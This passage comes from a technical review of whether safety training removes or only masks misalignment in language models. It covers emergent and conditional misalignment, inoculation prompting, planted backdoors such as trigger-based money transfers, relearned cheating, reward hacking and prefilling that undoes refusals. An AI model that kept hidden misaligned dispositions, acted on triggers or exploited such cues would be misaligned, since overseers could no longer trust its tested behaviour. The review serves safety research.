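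A fault counts as removed only if the difference is close to zero in all three comparisons, and as masked if it shows up only in the second or third. None of the studies below includes all three comparisons with a proper clean student, so each provides only partial evidence.

### What DPO and SFT did to a teacher's influence

Tang and Yen compared students on ordinary prompts after each had received one of three kinds of further training. The students had already learned from correct science answers written by either the unaltered Qwen3-32B or its harm-accepting copy. Safety SFT used 5,000 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. Generic DPO used preference pairs for the same prompts, with the safer response preferred. Targeted DPO used 5,000 pairs in the style of the harm-avoidance test. The preferred response gave up the goal to protect people in half of these pairs,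 and sacrificed cheap property to achieve the goal in the other half.

The table gives harm avoidance with and without DPO. The last two columns give the difference between the two teachers' students, calculated before rounding.

| Student and later training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 | 0.62 |
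| Qwen2.5-7B, generic DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted DPO | 54.0% | 38.9% | 15.0 | 0.61 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, none | 44.7% | 28.0% | 16.6 | 0.73 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, generic DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 | 0.33 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, targeted DPO | 62.6% | 55.0% | 7.6 | 0.31 |

DPO raised harm avoidance in every student, but the students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less than the others. Log-odds measure this gap better than rates do, because the same change in tendency moves a rate by fewer points when the rate is near 0% or 100%. They also allow a comparison with theory. At the optimum, preference fine-tuning adds the reward difference, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds of one answer over another, so the gap in log-odds between two students doesn't change if that addition is the same for both.

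Qwen2.5-7B came close to this prediction, especially with targeted DPO, but Granite-4.1-8B did not. If generic DPO had raised the log-odds of both Granite students equally, the student of the harm-accepting teacher would have reached 56% instead of the 65.5% it did reach.

The Granite averages suggest partial removal, but they are also compatible with no narrowing of the gap between the two students. If neither student ever avoids the harm in 21% of the scenarios, before or after generic DPO, then the gap in the other scenarios is 0.86 in log-odds both before and after. Rates for individual scenarios would show whether this is the case. The agreement for Qwen2.5-7B is also weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, since the formula describes fully optimized models on requests that the preference pairs cover, and the generic pairs came from a different kind of request.

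A developer without a clean student for comparison could easily have missed the remaining difference. After generic DPO, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm far more often than the unaltered teacher's student had before DPO. Refusal tests would not have revealed the difference either. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting teacher's students complied with 4.0% of harmful requests for Qwen and 0.5% for Granite after generic DPO, compared with 7.0% and 0.5% for the unaltered teacher's students.

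After safety SFT, harm avoidance fell to between 3% and 8% in all four students, compliance on HarmBench rose to at least 60%, and accuracy on unseen science questions dropped by 13 to 27 points. These results don't show that SFT is a worse remedy than DPO, because Tang and Yen used a peak learning rate 20 times as high for SFT, and the loss of accuracy suggests general damage. For Granite, the gap in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students shrank to 3.5 points, but this wasn't a repair, because both students had come close to never avoiding harm. In log-odds, the gap fell only from 0.73 to 0.66.

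Another test in the same study suggests that DPO's effect depended on the forbidden tool's name. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure while its permitted tool keeps failing and a forbidden one is available. The forbidden tool has either an openly harmful name, such as one mentioning forced privilege escalation, or an innocent one, but its description always states the harmful consequences. Among scenarios in which the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student called any tool, generic DPO lowered the share with forbidden calls from 74.7% to 26.4% under the harmful name, but only from 86.4% to 70.4% under the innocent one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 30.6% to 17.4% under the harmful name and from 46.0% to 39.4% under the innocent one.

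The Granite student seems to have learned to avoid a suspicious name more than the action behind it. However, after DPO it left more than half of the scenarios with the harmful name unfinished, and the benchmark counts unfinished scenarios as safe. Tang and Yen also didn't run this test on a student of an unaltered teacher after DPO, so it can't show how much of the remaining misbehavior came from the teacher.

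### Prompts that resemble the bad data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehavior that ordinary questions would miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code dataset, then used SFT to train them further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chats with replies written by GPT-4.1. They then asked the models the eight open questions from the original experiment, with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string.

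After training on 10,000 harmless chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and its TruthfulQA score was about the same as before any fine-tuning. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a second source of harmless chats.

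The remaining effect is real but small. The 0.41% rate is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, from eight questions each answered 100 times by the model from each of three training runs. Models trained on data that was 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chats gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same coding prompt, so later SFT had evidently removed most of the misbehavior in the coding context too. What was left would still be hard to find, because a tester would have to think of asking for a Python string and would then need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

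Mixing harmless chats into the insecure code from the start hid far more:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with 90% insecure code. The SFT loss may explain this. In a mixture, a student that writes insecure code in one format and behaves well in another fits all the data, so training keeps reinforcing the distinction. When the chats come afterwards, training no longer reinforces the bad behavior, but the chats don't directly oppose it in the coding format either.

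The topic of a question can also be the cue that triggers misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of which were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

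These results also qualify a control from the original emergent misalignment study, in which models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching seemed harmless outside programming. When Dubiński and colleagues put the open questions inside a similar classroom request, which stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the request alone didn't cause the misalignment.

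Diluting bad data may therefore look more effective than it is. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 47.4% of the time, statistically no different from a student trained only on the unaltered teacher's answers. Granite-4.1-8B needed three quarters of the answers replaced for the same result. They didn't search for contexts in which the disposition to accept harm might have survived.

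In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a larger effect of context after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on scores meant to reflect human preferences. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the models had become misaligned by learning to exploit flaws in their training rewards. RLHF on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Testing only on chat-like prompts therefore made the repair look complete. This result matters more for developers than the Python string does, because agent tasks are a normal use of a model and a tester would think of them.

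### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to prevent broad misbehavior while the student learns from bad data. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or excuses the bad behavior, then omit the instruction after training. The student can fit the bad answers by following the instruction, so its general behavior needs to change less. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude.

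Prompts can still bring the behavior back. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, reports that the system prompt "You write secure code" drew misaligned answers from models inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that the cue needn't mention code. They also trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers used that prompt again at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back at substantial rates. With a differently worded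 inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of cues brought it back, so the outcome depends heavily on the choice of prompt.

Two changes reduced misaligned answers after SFT on deliberately wrong trivia answers. One was training the model on wrong answers it had written itself. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under its inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after this training, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. The other was including written reasoning in the training answers, which lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The rate was still low, at 6.3%, when the researchers deleted that reasoning and trained on the final answers, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the improvement.

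A typed instruction shares words with many other prompts, which may be why so many of them act as cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest cues put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) therefore replaces the instruction with a learned label that ordinary text mostly can't reproduce. This left few working cues on several tasks, but it failed on one about harassment and one about agreeing with wrong answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a learned token at an earlier training stage, but a prompt that mentioned quarantine still raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions, and prompts about a sandbox or a simulation also raised it.

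### How quickly the behavior returns

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested suppression by training on bad examples again. They first taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,000 training questions, 80% included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had named it, and their answers followed the cue. The other 20% had no cue and kept their normal answers. After this training, when a cue was added to questions the model answered correctly without one, it switched to the cued option 70.3% of the time (the cheating rate).

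The researchers then tried to suppress the cheating. SFT used 1,000 new questions with cues, each with honest reasoning and the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each question and earned +1 for the right option and −1 for the planted one. Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning that starts some attempts partway through a recorded cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering. Finally, they trained each suppressed model further, either on the original cheating data or on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and programming examples:

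| Method | After suppression | After 500 original examples | After 2,000 original examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL's lead isn't universal. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT held up better after 2,000 original examples.

The return of cheating doesn't prove masking, because an untouched model might have learned to cheat just as fast. GPT-OSS-20B cheated 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to, and the model suppressed with SFT ended only nine points higher. He and colleagues didn't train the untouched model on the same 2,000 examples, and the original training can't replace that control. The original training took about 190 parameter updates to raise cheating by 44 points, whereas the later training took about 16 to raise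 it by 30. This difference suggests fast relearning, but models often learn fastest at the start, and the paper gives no figure for an untouched model after 16 updates.

The smaller rise after unrelated training is ambiguous for the same reason. All three suppressed models still cheated less than half as often as the untouched one, and they may have been moving back toward the model's original behavior rather than the behavior the researchers had planted.

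The paper does report a comparison for broad misbehavior. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open questions were misaligned, then suppressed this behavior with 500 general safety examples. They then trained the models on insecure code again. The table also includes what the paper calls the base model. This is apparently GPT-OSS-20B without any earlier training on insecure code, since it starts at 1.5%. The two reinforcement learning methods began with a short round of SFT.

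| Model | Before renewed training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed with reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

He and colleagues call the SFT suppression fragile because misbehavior nearly quadrupled. But the base model became misaligned faster than any of the three suppressed models, so this result isn't evidence that suppression left a hidden tendency to misbehave. Unrelated training didn't bring the misbehavior back, and after SFT suppression the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

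However, the base model is an imperfect control because it didn't receive the 500 safety examples, which might protect any model against insecure code. If a model without the original fault but with the same safety training would have reached only 4% after 2,000 insecure examples, then the 7.2% reached by the model suppressed with SFT would partly reflect its original fault. Separating the two effects requires four models, one for each combination of having or lacking the original fault and having or lacking the later safety training.

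The tests by He and colleagues also measured the return of misbehavior on open questions, without the coding prompt that Dubiński and colleagues used. The safety examples were prose answers of about 300 words, while the renewed training used code. A model that had learned to answer prose questions carefully could have become misaligned only in the coding format, and these tests would have counted it as resistant.

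In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a difference in answer length had made a model appear resistant to becoming misaligned again. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using SFT throughout. Initially, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the model returned to good behavior within 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the final round.

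*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides further evidence that earlier exposure speeds relearning. The researchers varied how long models trained on a dataset before training on something else and then returning to the first dataset. Models with longer first exposure learned faster on the return, even when the researchers controlled for the models' state at the start of that stage. This comes closer to the control missing from the cheating experiment, because the models differ mainly in their training history. According to the paper, a few steps of malicious training could fully restore emergent misalignment after a benign repair. The results for GPT-OSS-20B don't support this, but its repair used safety examples, which may protect better than ordinary benign data.

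### Cases in which the behavior disappeared

In the best-known failure to remove a planted behavior, Hubinger and colleagues in 2024 trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when a particular trigger appeared. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the behavior survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause misbehavior and train against them. The result doesn't establish that safety training always fails.

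Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found many cases in which SFT stopped a planted behavior even when its exact trigger was present. They first trained Qwen3-8B, working as an agent with tools, to take a harmful action when a trigger appeared, such as transferring money when a request mentioned Reykjavik or deleting a file when the user wrote in French. After this training, the model took the harmful action almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

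The researchers then tested what a developer could do without knowing the trigger or the action. The developer can teach the model a second trigger and action of their own, then train it to behave normally when the second trigger appears. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original behaviors. (The paper's counts of the other outcomes add up to 44, which would make the figure 62%.) In 19 cases, the original trigger set off the new action instead. After the second step, the original behavior occurred less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

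Behaviors were harder to remove when several were planted together, and the first step removed only about 36% of them. But when the researchers trained against one of the planted triggers, the other behaviors in the same model fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Unlike the sleeper agents' behavior, most of these behaviors largely disappeared after training that did not target them.

How precisely later training must target a fault evidently varies. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers repeatedly made Llama 3.1 unsafe and then tried to repair it with preference data. A general dataset lowered its unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and the score settled at about 0.77 after later rounds. The most effective repair reused the harmful preference pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, which requires knowing exactly what went wrong.

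The disappearances that Huang and colleagues report come closest to removal among these experiments, because the researchers knew the trigger and could test it directly. They still don't meet the full standard, because the researchers' summary counts a rate just below 5% as success and they didn't check whether the model would relearn the behavior faster than a clean one. A model can also still recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it. When the researchers trained models to acknowledge the second trigger and refuse the harmful action, the models stopped the action but kept announcing the trigger every time. At least one model that behaved normally on its original trigger still had traces of that trigger in its internal activity.

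## What later training changes inside the model

Later training can make a student behave well while leaving much of what caused the fault in place. To find out how much remains, researchers examine the model's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt and writes an answer. A fault has been removed when nothing inside the treated student makes it easier to bring the fault back than to produce it in a clean student. The treated student may still represent the subject of the fault, since even a clean student has to recognize insecure code in order to repair it, for example.

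Behavior alone can't settle this, because a model can keep an ability that its ordinary output never shows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of these expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the other half. But when an omitted expansion appeared in their input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the retained ones and used it to predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

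Suppression and forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes about ten times as many steps, but forgetting takes about a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues attribute forgetting to random drift that accumulates in the parameters. Pulling the parameters toward their original values delayed or prevented forgetting. Short training at a low learning rate would therefore stop a behavior long before it erased what supports that behavior. However, the models in this study retained the ability to interpret the deleted expansions, which doesn't prove that they would quickly start producing them again.

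### Changes to the first few tokens

Safety training can change a model's behavior a great deal by changing mainly how its answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. They used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ from another model. At each position $k$, they gave both models the request $x$ and the answer up to that point, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

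$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big)$$

The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. A change there is enough because the probability of an answer is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_2,\dots,h_N\mid x,h_1)$$

If training lowers the first factor from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely. The opening matters in base models too. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its responses had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

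They then started the safety-trained Llama 2's responses partway through a harmful answer. Without such a start, it complied with almost none of the requests. The table gives the share of harmful responses before and after extra training on 256 harmful requests, in which many of the refusals began up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
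|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to start refusing partway through a harmful answer. People don't normally write examples of this, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, which soon begin with refusals.

The same shallowness helps explain why fine-tuning can undo refusals so quickly. Six steps of training on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most at the first tokens. When Qi and colleagues strongly penalized changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, the rate after a full run on these examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. Recovery training gave less protection and left the model vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

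Even when training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, the model can still recognize harm later on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless responses, more clearly as the response grew longer. A change at only a few positions also isn't necessarily a weakness. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model learns to assess a request before committing to a decision, and its difference from the untrained model peaks near that decision and then fades.

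These measurements concern refusals, but developers could adapt the partway test to inherited errors. They could start an answer to a temperature question with "Multiply by 5/9" and see whether the student then makes the Fahrenheit mistake. They would also need to give a clean student the same opening for comparison, since any language model tends to continue the text it is given.

### DPO and the sources of toxic text

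Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of an unwanted behavior before and after DPO. They used GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model. Part of each of its layers adds up many fixed vectors $v_i$:

$$\sum_i \sigma(a\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $a$ is the model's current activation, and the key $k_i$ determines when $v_i$ contributes. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero unless the activation and the key point in similar directions. Using a classifier trained on toxic comments, the researchers found vectors that make insults and obscenities more likely.

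DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The vectors that promote toxic text hardly changed, but many tiny changes elsewhere in the model shifted its activations away from the keys that trigger them. Making seven of these keys ten times as large raised the score to 0.458, so the vectors could still produce toxic text.

Lee and colleagues also found that every component of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. This similarity is weaker evidence of masking than the restored toxicity, because the fine-tuning that instills a fault may also move the parameters very little. A clean student and a faulty one would then look nearly identical by this measure. In addition, GPT-2 had learned its toxicity in pretraining, and a fault learned from a small set of instruction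 data might be less firmly established.

Later work disputes part of the mechanism. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took each model before DPO and set the contributions of its 256 most toxic vectors to their levels after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts across the network, including stronger contributions from vectors that oppose toxic text. When they adjusted four much broader groups of vectors, toxicity fell by more than it had under DPO in two models and by most of that amount in the other two.

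Yang and colleagues also found that the vectors themselves barely changed, so the disagreement is about where DPO acts. This matters for auditing because a developer who checked only the few most toxic vectors would miss most of what DPO had done, and might also miss most of what later training could undo.

### Do models return to their earlier training?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a little new data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, and let $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$. They prove that as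 the new data grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are equal up to constant factors. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast.

The theorem is a doubtful guide to actual fine-tuning. It treats the model as if it learned all three datasets together, whereas in practice the new data comes last. It also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. The result depends heavily on such assumptions. For example, if the datasets had no text in common and the model simply learned their mixture, adding new data would dilute the other two equally.

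The experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In another test, loss was lower when a later checkpoint was trained on an earlier one's answers than when an earlier checkpoint was trained on a later one's. The researchers interpret this as resistance to alignment, but the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict.

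*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that models can return toward their earlier behavior after either aligned or misaligned fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on misaligned answers lost most of their misbehavior within a few steps of benign training. A pull toward pretrained behavior would therefore make a fault easier to remove if it came from instruction data, but harder to remove if it was already in the pretraining data. Such a pull can't explain why models relearned faster after a longer first exposure, so they must retain something from that exposure.

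How long alignment lasts depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. In the same study, models trained on safe answers in one fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied answers, even when the later data were ordinary instructions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that aligned models revert most when trained on examples whose answers are least like what they would have predicted.

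### OpenAI's realignment experiment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that emergent misalignment can quickly disappear from ordinary tests. They had made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, and they then fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the main misalignment score fell to 0.1% with secure code, because of a single ambiguous answer, and to 0.5% with health advice.

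Other measures recovered more slowly. Every kind of misbehavior in a broader set of tests declined, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original subject may reverse the bad training, while data from another subject mainly stops the misbehavior from spreading.

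The features tied to misalignment became less active too. However, in the model retrained on health advice, the "toxic persona" feature stayed above its original level even though the main misalignment score was nearly normal. A similar mismatch had appeared in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before, and the model was more deceptive on other tests. Increased activity in this feature can therefore indicate problems that the main test misses.

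A drop in a feature's activity on the test prompts is harder to interpret, because a prompt that resembles the bad training data might still activate it strongly. The toxic vectors in GPT-2 also became less active after DPO, but they still promoted toxic output when researchers scaled up their keys. The features also came from only one layer of GPT-4o, and no single feature accounted for all the misbehavior, so part of the fault could persist elsewhere.

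Steering could provide a better test. Researchers could add the toxic persona feature in the same amounts to the retrained model and to a clean one. If the retrained model misbehaved at a lower amount, then some of the changes from the bad training would remain, even if the feature's normal activity had returned to its original level.

### Corrections during pretraining

The evidence on timing comes mainly from attempts to suppress knowledge rather than behavior. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about a billion parameters from scratch, with medicine as the unwanted subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the pretraining data. In their own method, every 50 training steps they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To measure how long the suppression lasted, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers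 until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For the largest models, this took:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

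Suppression during pretraining lasted about 14 times as long as unlearning afterwards. Timing may not fully explain the difference, because the unlearning used a different technique, which pushes the model's activations on medical text toward a random direction. Two million tokens is also only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi found that, for the same number of suppression steps, suppression was harder to undo when it started 60% of the way through pretraining than when it started at the beginning. In models with about half a billion parameters, an early start gave roughly 85% as much resistance as the later one and did less damage to general knowledge and biology.

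These results may not carry over to faults from instruction data. Relearning medicine requires many facts, while a harmful disposition may need only a small change in how the model uses what it already knows. With insecure code, for example, training on harmless chats countered the effects of the bad data better when it came afterward than when the two were mixed.

### Distillation into a fresh model

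Distillation could avoid reusing the old parameters. A developer would suppress the fault in one model, have it answer many requests, and train a fresh model on the answers. Only what affects those answers can transfer to the fresh model, so a source of misbehavior that stays inactive while the old model writes them should not transfer.

The approximation used earlier to explain subliminal learning makes this more exact. Let $\Delta_F$ be the change in parameters that instilled the fault and $\Delta_S$ the change that suppressed it. If the fresh model starts from the same parameters as the old one did before either change, its first training step is roughly:

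$$\Delta_{\text{fresh}}=\eta J^{\mathsf T}J(\Delta_F+\Delta_S)$$

Here $J$ is the same matrix as before, calculated for the chosen requests. If the suppression exactly cancels the fault's effect on those requests, then $J(\Delta_F+\Delta_S)=0$ and the fresh model learns neither change. If the suppression works only in ordinary chats and the requests also include coding templates, the fresh model can still learn part of the fault. What the fresh model learns therefore depends on both the choice of requests and the quality of the suppression.

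This is a prediction about one small training step, not a result from distilling suppressed models. Tang and Yen's experiments are a reason for caution, because student models trained on their teachers' correct science answers picked up a disposition to accept harm, although nobody had tried to suppress that disposition in the teachers. Distillation also can't remove a fault that the fresh model already has from pretraining. To test the method, researchers could compare how quickly the suppressed, distilled and clean models learn the fault from the same bad examples.
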